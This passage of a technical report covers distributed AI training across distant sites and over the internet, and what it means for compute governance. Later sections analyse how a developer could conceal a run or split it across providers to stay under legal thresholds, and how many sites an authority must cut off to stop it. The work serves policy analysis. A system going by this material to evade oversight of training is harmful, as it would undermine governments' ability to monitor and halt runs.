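For example, a parameter of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit copy changes. At the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, one update moves it by about 0.000003, so it takes around 13 updates in the same direction to change the copy. The trainer can therefore send only the few 16-bit values that changed, and each generator still ends up with exactly the model it would have had from the whole file. Pre-training typically uses learning rates about 100 times higher, so this method doesn't reduce the data sent by as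 much.

In live training over the public internet, this cut the data sent per update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes. At 60 Mbps, that would shorten each transfer from 31 minutes to 14 seconds. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a roughly 100-fold reduction without losing information.

Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, tested a similar method with a trainer in the United States and generators in Canada, connected at 0.5 to 1 Gbps. They estimated that training models with 4 to 14 billion parameters was 1.3 to 8.9% slower than in a single data center. They calculated the single-data-center speed by replacing their measured transfer times with those of a fast internal network. Spreading four generators over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland reduced speed by 13.7% compared with keeping them all in Canada. Their 4-billion-parameter model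 did about as well on two mathematics benchmarks as one trained with full transfers.

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has used the approach at a much larger scale. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters using generators in the United States and Europe. After every step, the trainer uploaded the compressed changes to ordinary cloud storage. Each group of generators downloaded them from there, without any direct connection to the trainer.

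| Run | Parameters | Full copy at 16 bits | Sent per new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar and colleagues) | 32 billion | 62 GB | 62 GB |
| Live internet run (Miahi and Belilovsky) | 7 billion | 14 GB | 108 MB |
| United States to Canada (Ruan and colleagues) | 8 billion | 15.6 GB | 202 MB |
| Composer 2 (*Composer 2 Technical Report*) | 1.04 trillion | about 2 TB | "a handful of gigabytes" |

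When many generators share a site, only one of them has to download new parameters from far away. In *TensorHub*'s (2026) test between two data centers, the first copy of the model at the remote site waited 2.5 seconds for the parameters. The other copies there then got them over the local network in under half a second.

### How old an attempt can be

Slow transfers matter less if the trainer can use older attempts, but the evidence on how much lag is safe is mixed. Before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards kept pace with those of a model trained without lag. Ruan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model did worse as lag increased. With full transfers, it scored 72.8% on AIME 2024 at a lag of one step, 67.4% at two steps and 63.0% at four.

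The two tests measured different things, and rewards on training problems can look fine while scores on new problems fall. The lags aren't directly comparable either, because a step in INTELLECT-2's main run contained eight updates, while Ruan and colleagues measured lag in single updates.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that the highest learning rate at which training stays stable is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps between synchronizations. Doubling that interval roughly halves the highest stable rate, so a developer can train on older attempts by accepting slower learning.

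Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, treat the lag as a setting that the developer chooses. With an 8-billion-parameter model, lags of up to six steps kept results within about 5% of training without lag, while a lag of 11 could make training unstable. They also derive how many generators a run needs. If the trainer sends out a new version every κ steps, it stays busy as long as

$$\kappa T_{\text{train}} \ge T_{\text{broadcast}} + \frac{\kappa R}{\mu}$$

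where T_train is the time per step, T_broadcast is the time to send out a version, R is the number of attempts per step, and μ is the number of attempts per second that all the generators produce together. With INTELLECT-2's times of 22 and 14 minutes, sending a version after every step leaves 8 of every 22 minutes for generating. Sending one after every second step leaves 30 of every 44, so about half as many generators are enough. The rule is cautious, because it treats the whole transfer as lost time.

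Song and colleagues used four A100 data-center chips as the trainer and rented RTX 5090 gaming cards as generators. Each gaming card cost $0.35 an hour, compared with $3.06 for an A100. For an 8-billion-parameter model, reaching a given accuracy cost about a third less than in a data center. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 76 gaming cards replaced 10 H100 chips, but the saving was only 4.6%.

### The small center

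All these large runs still depended on a trainer in one place. INTELLECT-2 also relied on Prime Intellect's relay servers and validators, and on central services that found new machines and assigned them work. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that those services could be single points of failure.

Splitting up the trainer is possible in principle. Miahi and Belilovsky divided the updating among four trainers, which synchronized as in DiLoCo but sent only changes large enough to affect the 16-bit copies. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange instead of 30.5, and the model did about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. But the trainers could take only four or eight steps between exchanges, because the attempts would otherwise become too outdated, and they needed about 2.6 Gbps of bandwidth to stay busy 90% of the time. Nobody appears to have tried this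 in a large run over the internet.

But the center doesn't have to be big. Not counting the memory needed for activations, one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and a model the size of Composer 2 would need about 26 such servers. A trainer of that size would be much harder to spot than a pre-training campus. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* raises this concern about reinforcement learning in general, but quotes the researcher Ege Erdil's caution that the new paradigm is still poorly understood.

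Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from, and both INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 started from models that other companies had trained. Machines almost anywhere can then do most of the work by generating attempts at problems, but only the trainer can use those attempts to improve the model. If the trainer stops, the generators can keep solving problems with the last version they received, but the model will not improve.

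## One training run across a company's distant data centers

Researchers developed low-bandwidth training for slow connections. The largest AI developers can avoid such connections because they can afford private fiber between their own data centers. With enough fiber, sites hundreds of miles apart can exchange full gradients at every step.

### Why companies split their runs

Companies spread a training run across distant data centers mainly because of electricity. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company built its second Fairwater site in Atlanta, far from the first in Wisconsin, because the supply of land and power required it to spread the work out. By November 2026, other companies had the same problem. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single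 data centers.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes obstacles to building a single huge site in the United States. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five would take "some work". Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry that demand for AI will fall, or that a young AI company will go bankrupt, after they have paid for new power lines, so several smaller customers in different regions are less risky for them.

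The grid also has spare capacity, because power companies build for peak demand and many plants stand idle most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers if the data centers cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

Splitting a run also complicates the software, adds long links that can fail, and requires permits in several states. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to make each site as large as they can and to link sites only when a site can't get more power. Crusoe, a data center developer, says its planned Wyoming campus could eventually reach 10 GW.

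### What companies have linked so far

A run across "several data centers" may just mean several buildings on the same campus. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) states that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably takes up more than one building. A signal between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. The paper's system therefore keeps each replica inside one building, or one zone of it, and puts different replicas in different buildings. The constant traffic within a replica stays on short cables, and only the exchange between replicas travels further.

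Google seems to have been early to split training runs across data centers, but little is public about how it did so. Transformer reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, but the number of sites and the distance between them are unknown. Kryś and colleagues also list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as split runs, again with unknown distances. Epoch AI says Google used several nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, and guesses there were two to four. Google has sites that would suit longer links. SemiAnalysis describes three around Omaha and Council Bluffs that are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Google Cloud says its newer Virgo network can join 134,000 chips and extend across several data centers.

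Microsoft has made the most ambitious public claims. Its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire, and the company says its linked sites can work on a single training job. It deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, some new and some bought years earlier for other purposes. Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft finished its first Wisconsin data center by June 2026. But neither of its announcements names a model that the two sites trained together, so they are better evidence of what Microsoft built than of how well it works.

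Other evidence suggests that such distances are manageable. Epoch AI mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. StorageReview reports that a smaller company, the cloud provider WhiteFiber, also linked two clusters of H200 chips 52 miles apart at 111.2 Tbps.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a much larger run of this kind in detail. It would use 10 GW, including cooling, which is more than the five largest AI data centers of late 2026 use together. The power would come from the spare capacity of 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, between Illinois, Georgia and New Jersey. A data center would stand next to each plant, and 4,800 km of fiber would join the data centers in a ring.

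The plants have an average of 436 MW to spare. Rock Springs in Maryland has about 779 MW, because it produces only 2% of what it could in a year, and the smallest, in Rockford, Illinois, has 307 MW. Each site gets a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power, so Rock Springs would process about 8% of the tokens and Rockford about 3%. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available and uses them as a rough guide to where power could be found.

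The sites would hold about 51,000 racks with 3.7 million chips. In 100 days, at 30% of their theoretical speed, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using this compute to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Very large batches bring little benefit, and Epoch AI extrapolates from published research that the useful limit for this run is about 1.1 billion tokens. That gives

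$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 10^{12}}{1.1 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.8 \text{ million steps}, \qquad \frac{100 \text{ days}}{1.8 \text{ million}} \approx 4.8 \text{ seconds per step}$$

Epoch AI wants synchronization to add no more than 5%, or about 250 milliseconds per step. Part of that goes to the distance. Light in fiber needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so 4,800 km takes 24 milliseconds. The rest goes to the gradients. In a ring that passes data both ways, every link carries about one full gradient in each direction. At 16 bits per number and 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second, the total is

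$$24 \text{ ms} + \frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{6 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 24 + 192 = 216 \text{ ms}$$

The run would therefore take at most five days longer than on one campus. The delay could be shorter, because the estimate assumes that the chips do nothing during the exchange, whereas they could start sending the first gradients while still computing the others.

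A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would add little to the project's cost. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and its installation and $120 million for the switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks another $150 billion, so the network comes to less than 0.5% of the construction cost and less than 0.2% of the total.

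### Objections about distance and cost

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, they simulated training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 chips split between two data centers. With H100 chips and ordinary fiber, training was about 26 times slower when the data centers were 1,000 km apart than when they were 0.3 km apart. They conclude that the best distance is 10 to 100 km. Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska are within that range of each other, but Microsoft's are 700 miles (about 1,130 km) apart.

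The two results differ mostly because of how often the sites wait for a signal to cross the fiber. In Epoch AI's design they wait once per step, and 24 milliseconds is only 0.5% of a five-second step. Papavasileiou and colleagues simulated a separate exchange for each layer of the model. If the sites in Epoch AI's design had to wait 100 times in sequence, the delays would total 2.4 seconds, or half the step. More bandwidth wouldn't help much, and doubling it in the simulation hardly made a difference. A developer can avoid much of the problem by combining the exchanges, which the simulation didn't test. Papavasileiou and colleagues, who work for the fiber manufacturer Corning, also found that hollow-core fiber, which carries signals faster, reduces the slowdown from 26-fold to 17-fold.

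*GeoPipe* (2025) calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers impractical because they are expensive and use their capacity inefficiently. Epoch AI's design would indeed leave capacity unused, since its links would carry gradients for only about 4% of each step. But this matters little to a company that has already committed $240 billion. If a low-bandwidth method wasted just 1% of the hardware, the company would lose $2.4 billion, about six times the price of the whole network.

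The loss could be much larger than that. With DiLoCo, each of the 23 sites would hold one replica, and the run would need about 1.8 times as much computation by Epoch AI's rough rule for the replica penalty. The penalty shrinks for larger models, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic for a model with 72 trillion parameters. Still, a company that can build the fiber will usually want to. Low-bandwidth methods are more attractive to a company that can't get the fiber in time, has sites on different continents, or wants to use clusters it has only rented.

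### Two clusters 9,000 miles apart

Core Automation trained a model with about 32 billion parameters across two clusters about 9,000 miles apart, linked by a 25 Gbps connection. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The company described the run in November 2026 in *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands*. Google has also trained a model across four regions, using a version of DiLoCo.

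The table shows how long it takes to send one full set of 16-bit gradients over different links, leaving out the delay from distance.

| Link | Speed | 32 billion parameters | 72 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 6 Pbps | 0.09 milliseconds | 0.19 seconds |
| WhiteFiber | 111.2 Tbps | 5 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| Core Automation | 25 Gbps | 20 seconds | 13 hours |
| Home upload | 60 Mbps | 2.4 hours | 7 months |

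For a model the size of Core Automation's, a 20-second transfer at every step would seriously slow training. If each step took five seconds, making the transfer once every 100 steps would add only 4% to the run's time. Distance adds far less delay, since a signal takes roughly 70 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles through fiber.

A run with two clusters also avoids most of the replica penalty, so a company can expect to lose little model quality even if the clusters are on opposite sides of the world, though it can't assume the same for 23 sites.

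### How visible linked sites are

Even with 10 GW divided among 23 sites, every site would be large. The average site would hold about 2,200 racks and 160,000 chips. Even the one in Rockford would be about as large as the largest AI data center in the world in August 2024, and about three times the size at which Epoch AI usually starts tracking a facility. Construction is also hard to hide. Microsoft's first Wisconsin data center involved about 10,000 construction workers, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026).

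Transformer's article argues on similar grounds that governments could keep track of training spread over several sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing power for frontier models, even when they combine locations. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share that information to detect anyone splitting a run among several providers. Connecting the sites would also take large amounts of fiber, and the construction would be easy to see.

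The need for new fiber is the weakest part of Epoch AI's design, because some of the cable may already be in the ground. Kryś and colleagues mention the large amount of unused "dark fiber" in the United States, and Microsoft repurposed cables it already owned. Existing routes might still not have enough to spare, since the design needs about 120 fiber pairs along the whole route and a standard cable has 144. Streaming DiLoCo would need far less. If the sites sent 4-bit values in eight fragments and allowed five steps for each transfer, the links would need roughly 1.5 Tbps, which two of the 64 channels on a single fiber pair could carry. Nobody has tested the method on a model anywhere near this size, but if it worked, new cables would be unnecessary.

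Fiber also sets a minimum size for the sites. To feed two links of 6 Pbps, a site needs enough network ports, and each rack in Epoch AI's design provides 28.8 Tbps:

$$\frac{2 \times 6{,}000 \text{ Tbps}}{28.8 \text{ Tbps per rack}} \approx 417 \text{ racks} \approx 82 \text{ MW}$$

Moving some of the work to other network devices could halve this, but a site that synchronizes such a large model at every step would still draw about 40 MW. With a low-bandwidth method, memory sets the limit instead. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica needs 1.15 petabytes, or about 80 racks with 14 terabytes each, which draw about 16 MW. A data center of that size is much less conspicuous, and a smaller model would fit in a smaller one.

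In a footnote, Epoch AI considers a run across 1,000 or more sites and sees little benefit in it, "except perhaps for concealing them." If a developer tried to conceal a 10 GW run by dividing it among 16 MW sites, each with its own replica, it would have 625 replicas. By the same rough rule as before, the run would need about 3.5 times as much computation. To finish in the same time, the developer would need 35 GW instead of 10, along with millions more chips, and buying those chips would be hard to hide.

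A more realistic concern is that an authority could see every site without knowing which ones were working together. A dedicated cable between two data centers suggests that they share a job, but ordinary network traffic is much weaker evidence, especially if the sites exchange data rarely. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split a run among cloud providers to stay below a legal threshold for computing power. Investigators might notice the data volumes and internet addresses, but each provider would see only its own part of the run. The developer could also delay exchanges to disguise the pattern. INTELLECT-1 synchronized only every 38 minutes, and a few extra training steps between exchanges would make little difference.

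### Stopping a run with many sites

A government can order a company to stop a training run whether the run uses one site or 23. The number of sites matters when the order fails, for instance because the company refuses or has lost control of its systems, and someone has to cut off each site directly.

Individual sites may be easy to cut off from power. Microsoft chose Atlanta for its reliable grid and left out the usual on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips there. If the grid connection failed, those chips would stop, but the Wisconsin site could keep running because it is on a different part of the grid.

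Epoch AI's 23 plants are spread over nine states, but two pairs, one in Georgia and one in New Jersey, are nearly adjacent. Five plants in northern Illinois together have 1,917 MW, 19% of the total. Cutting off that area would interrupt a run that synchronizes at every step, because the other sites would be waiting for gradients that never arrive. Once the operator removed the missing sites from the ring, the rest could continue with larger shares of each batch. A run that lost northern Illinois at the start would take about 124 days instead of 100. To halve the run's speed, an authority would have to shut down at least the nine largest sites.

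## What happens when a site is cut off

Large training runs frequently lose hardware, so developers have developed ways to continue without it. The same methods determine what happens when a run loses a whole site, whether to a storm or a government order.

### Why one failure stops an ordinary run

When one replica fails in ordinary data parallelism, all the others stop too because, as *SPARe* (2026) points out, the replicas can no longer average their gradients. The operator then replaces the failed machine, and all the replicas restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's state.

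In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed one of eight processes, each on its own chip, in eight kinds of small training run. Six kinds stopped completely, including ordinary data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. The surviving processes took ten minutes to detect the failure, because the software waits that long for a missing process by default.

The other two kinds kept going because neither required every worker to take part. In one, a central server used whatever gradients arrived within five seconds, and the run lost about 14% of its speed, roughly the missing worker's share. In the other, each chip averaged its parameters only with its neighbors in a ring, and the neighbors dropped the failed chip within about half a second.

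In large runs, restarting everything after each failure wastes much of the training time. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes in a run of that size, and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 44% of the time for training. Meta instead restarts only the replica with the broken chip while the others continue. The returning replica copies the current parameters from the others while they work on the next batch, and contributes a gradient of zero to that batch so that all the replicas end up in the same state. This raised the effective training time to 80%. But the replicas still exchange full gradients at every step, so the method needs very fast links between them.

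### How Decoupled DiLoCo avoids waiting

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google method that combines this kind of fault tolerance with infrequent synchronization. The method divides the chips into groups called learners, and each learner trains a full copy of the model. The learners send their results to a central synchronizer, which holds the shared model and takes the outer steps. The synchronizer does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

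As in Streaming DiLoCo, fragments of the model take turns. Google used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so that one fragment was due at every step. For each fragment:

1. The learners report how many steps and tokens they have processed since its last update, and go on training.
2. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, has reported. In most of the experiments, the quorum was one.
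3. If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer for other learners. This extra time is the grace window.
4. It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported, combines their changes and takes an outer step.
5. It sends out the new fragment, and the learners overwrite their own versions with it.

The whole exchange may take up to two training steps without delaying anyone, so the spare time is

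$$T_{\text{spare}} = 2\,T_{\text{step}} - \left(T_{\text{quorum}} + T_{\text{sync}}\right)$$

If a step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 1 second, and synchronizing takes 4, the synchronizer has 5 seconds to spare and can use some of that time as a grace window.

Slow or damaged learners get less influence on the shared model. Each learner's weight is

$$w_m = \text{tokens}_m \times \frac{\text{tokens}_m}{\text{steps}_m}$$

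Suppose learner A has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens since the last exchange. Learner B runs at half the speed, so it has taken 12 such steps and gets half of A's weight. Learner C has lost half its chips and has taken 24 steps of half a million tokens. It has processed as many tokens as B but gets a quarter of A's weight, because smaller batches give noisier gradients. An offline learner gets a weight of zero.

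Losing learners could also change the length of the outer steps. Pseudo-gradients largely cancel out when averaged, so an average over five learners is typically about 26% longer than one over eight. For most of the model, the synchronizer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the outer step about the same length however many learners contribute.

The grace window mattered a lot. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mix of two chip generations, where the slowest learners were about 18% behind the fastest, and added random differences in speed. The last two columns give average benchmark scores in percent.

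| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 learners | no | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 of 8 learners | no | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 of 8 learners | yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The window let most learners arrive in time for each exchange, although the run could still proceed with only one. Without it, the synchronizer usually took in one learner at a time, and the model got worse. Covenant-72B also tolerated peers joining and leaving, but its peers worked in fixed rounds.

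### How a learner comes back

After a short interruption, a learner carries on with its old parameters, and the regular exchanges replace all of them within 24 steps.

A learner that has been away for longer, or is new to the run, first needs a recent copy of the parameters and AdamW's running averages. It connects to the synchronizer, reads the time stamp on the first fragment it receives, and requests the copy from a healthy learner, which sends it as soon as it has received the update with that time stamp. During the transfer, the receiving learner stores the fragments that the synchronizer sends out, and applies them once the copy is complete. The other learners don't have to stop unless the transfer takes longer than 24 steps.

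So one working site is enough to bring back any number of others, as long as they can reach it and the synchronizer.

### Goodput under random failures

Google tested the method against simulated hardware failures in which each chip fails at random, once a year on average. A failed chip takes a slice of neighboring chips offline, and the slice returns after a random delay. Resizing a group of chips takes tens of seconds. The table shows the resulting goodput, the share of available machine time spent on useful training.

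| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, cannot resize | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, can resize | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's post announcing the method, compares the 88% with the 27%. The 58% is a fairer baseline, because Google's report on Gemini 2.5 had already described conventional training that can drop a broken slice and continue.

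The method limits each failure to a single learner but doesn't make failures rarer. When 1.2 million chips are split among eight learners, each learner has 150,000 chips, and goodput is 88%, the same as for a conventional run on 150,000 chips.

Google's simulation assumes a high failure rate, equal to one failure every 26 seconds with 1.2 million chips. Meta estimates one every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, or one per chip every 3.4 years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation. At that frequency, conventional training that can resize has a goodput of nearly 80%, and training with eight learners reaches about 96%. The advantage of eight learners would still be worth a lot of money, but it would be about half as large as at the assumed rate.

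### Model quality and bandwidth

Google trained models under these simulated failures, using on the order of 1,000 chips and shrinking the batches to match what a larger cluster would have lost. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% on text and 58.6% on vision. A conventionally trained model without failures averaged 70.1% and 58.7%. Douillard gives overall averages of 64.1% and 64.4%, respectively.

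After fine-tuning, the results were more mixed. The decoupled model did better on grade-school mathematics (28.7% versus 23.8%) and worse on a test of knowledge (18.3% versus 21.4%). The largest models in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters. In a smaller model, 16 learners did slightly worse than eight, which is consistent with the replica penalty.

Google's headline bandwidth figure is 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism. This figure also comes from a simulation, which used a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. It assumes 4-bit values, and with 16-bit values the method needs 3.3 Gbps.

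Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread over four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as it would have been with all the learners in one data center. Douillard writes that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run. The run is good evidence that the method works over long distances. Google doesn't report cutting off a region during this run, but in other tests it removed entire learners and training continued.

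### Losing three sites out of eight

Suppose that eight equal sites each hold one learner, and that the run should take 80 days. On day 20, an authority cuts off three of the sites for good. The other five have five eighths of the original computing power, so the remaining 60 days of work take them

$$60 \times \frac{8}{5} = 96 \text{ days}$$

and the run finishes on day 116. The run also loses whatever the three sites had learned since they last sent each fragment, which is at most about 24 steps in Google's setup. The next table gives the time needed to finish after other cut-offs on day 20.

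| Sites cut off | Remaining speed | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 69 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 96 |
| 6 | 2/8 | 240 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 480 |

Every surviving site has a full copy of the model, so even a single one could continue the training, however slowly, or use the half-trained model. An authority therefore has to find all eight sites to stop the run completely, though finding six would delay it considerably.

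A developer could reduce the damage from each cut-off by using more and smaller sites. A run on 625 sites, for example, would still work after losing half of them. But spreading a run this way makes it less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models runs on small sites with 100 Mbps connections. With seven sites, the same amount of computation achieved about 60% as much as it would at a single site. With 625 sites and a larger model, it achieved about 15% as much. These figures are extrapolated far beyond any experiment, and the two cases also use different chips, but they give a sense of how much efficiency is lost.

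### When no site holds the whole model

The results are very different for a model split by layers, because every batch has to pass through all the parts. If all the sites that hold a particular part go offline, the run stops, no matter how many other sites are still working.

SWARM copes with unreliable machines by having several of them hold each part. *Go With The Flow* (2025) describes a similar system in which a machine that gets no reply within a set time sends its work to another holder of the same part. If there isn't one, the machine passes a refusal back up the chain, and the system may postpone the batch.

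Suppose the eight sites split the model into four parts, with two sites holding each part. If two sites fail at random, the chance that they hold the same part is 4 in 28, or about 14%. If three fail, the chance of losing both copies of some part rises to about 43%. But an authority that knows the layout can stop the run by cutting off two sites that hold the same part. If every site held a full copy of the model, the authority would have to cut off all eight.

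The surviving sites are also left with only pieces of a model. Shutting down Pluralis's own machines would have stopped the Pluralis-8B run, because nobody else held the first and last parts of the model.

The missing part of the model can be restored if someone has a saved copy. *All is Not Lost* (2025) reports a way to rebuild a lost middle part approximately without one, though the model then learns more slowly. Learning suffers badly when the method is used on the first or last part.

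### Random failures and deliberate cut-offs

Google reports an uptime of 100% for eight learners with 1.2 million chips, meaning that at least one learner was always training. That result depends on the failures being independent. In the simulation, a single group of 150,000 chips is stopped about 12% of the time. If eight such groups fail independently, the chance that all of them are down at once is

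$$0.12^{8} \approx 4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one second per year. Eight sites that get a shutdown order on the same morning don't fail independently, so the calculation says nothing about them. Nor does anyone repair them an hour later. In the simulation, lost chips keep coming back, which is why goodput settles at 88%, whereas after a lasting cut-off the speed stays down until the developer finds new chips.

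Google also tested whether a run could use chips that are only free at certain times. It started with four permanent learners and added up to 12 more in a cycle like day and night. Whenever the extra learners left, the run shrank from 16 learners to four. The final model scored 60.7% on text and 46.1% on vision, compared with 60.6% and 46.2% for a run that stayed at four learners throughout. So losing three quarters of the learners doesn't seem to harm the model, at least one with 2 billion parameters. But these departures were planned, and the synchronizer stayed online. When INTELLECT-1 lost several servers at once, its team had to go back to a saved copy.

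The synchronizer is the obvious target for a deliberate attack on the training run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between algorithmic centralization, where the replicas synchronize through a single server, and operational centralization, where an organization tells the machines what to do. Decoupled DiLoCo is centralized in both ways. Google has not reported any experiments that remove the synchronizer.

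If it disappeared, the learners would keep training on their own data, since they never wait for it. They would drift apart, and after a while there would be eight different models, each improving at an eighth of the original speed. The same thing happens to a site that loses its network connection but not its power.

The synchronizer also has one section for each learner, and the design relies on that section staying online when the learner fails. If a learner and its section were in the same building, a power cut would shut down both, and the operator would presumably have to reconfigure the synchronizer before the other sites could continue together.

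### Moving the synchronizer and restoring the model

An operator who had prepared for this could move the synchronizer fairly easily. The synchronizer mainly needs to store the shared model and the outer momentum, which together take two numbers per parameter. At 32 bits per number, a 12-billion-parameter model needs 96 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 5.4 terabytes and therefore several servers, but they wouldn't need AI chips either.

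The new synchronizer could get a recent version of the parameters from any learner. Only the momentum might be lost, and with DiLoCo's usual setting of 0.9, it would build back up to nearly 90% of its normal strength in about 20 outer steps. Organizing the switch is harder, because the learners need the new synchronizer's address and must be configured to trust it. Someone has to arrange this in advance or contact the sites after the cut-off.

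Saved copies protect a run even if every site goes down. To resume training exactly, a developer needs the 32-bit parameters and AdamW's two running averages, which together take up 12 bytes per parameter. For DeepSeek-V3, this is about 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

Saving a consistent copy of the system's state takes some care when the learners are at different steps. In Google's system, the synchronizer saves its own state and marks its next messages, and each learner saves its state when it receives a marked message. The copy leaves out offline learners, but they can later get what they need from a healthy one, so a useful copy doesn't require every site to survive.

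A developer can resume a run from saved checkpoints, so shutting off the power only pauses it unless the authority also seizes the copies or keeps the developer from getting other chips. The same is true of a conventional run in a single building, but in distributed training the other sites can continue while one is shut off.

### Synchronizing without a center

Replicas can also do without a central synchronizer by averaging in pairs, a method called gossip. Suppose four replicas hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12. If the first two average with each other and the last two do the same, they hold 2, 2, 10 and 10. If each replica then averages with one from the other pair, all four hold 6, the overall average. With random pairs, agreement takes longer. For M replicas, one round multiplies their squared distance from the average by

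$$\frac{M-2}{2(M-1)}$$

on average, which is 0.43 for eight replicas. Five rounds would remove about 98.5% of the disagreement if the replicas weren't training in between.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper by Pluralis researchers presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines gossip with DiLoCo. It splits each synchronization into two parts. One averages the parameters from the last outer step in the background while the replicas take their next inner steps. The other averages the newest pseudo-gradients, and the replicas have to wait for it. Each part can average across all the replicas, across random pairs, or not at all.

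They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens with eight replicas and H = 100, and simulated the share of time the chips would spend computing at two connection speeds.

| Background averaging | Averaging with waiting | Perplexity | Computing at 100 Mbps | Computing at 200 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all (ordinary DiLoCo) | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| all | pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |
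| pairs | pairs | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| all | none | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |

The version that uses only pairs of replicas is the most interesting for resisting a cut-off, because it never needs all the replicas to complete an exchange together. The researchers also simulated connections that fail 5% of the time. The pairs-only version lost no computing time, because a failed exchange between two replicas just leaves them slightly more different until a later round, whereas an average over all replicas has to start again after a failure.

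With eight replicas, the gossip method's perplexity was only 2% higher than DiLoCo's. After 10 billion tokens, the difference was about 11% with 16 replicas, compared with 4% with eight. That is discouraging for running gossip over hundreds of sites, where losing a few would matter least. The versions closest to DiLoCo in quality still average over all the replicas in the background, so a missing site can hold them up until the others drop it.

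Nobody permanently removed a replica in these experiments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* says full fault tolerance "remains a challenge", especially when delays are correlated or only some of the replicas can communicate. A deliberate cut-off could easily cause both problems. For example, if a government blocked the links between two groups of sites, each group would keep averaging among its own members, and the run would split into two slower runs with different models.

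## How much computing power could be gathered outside large data centers

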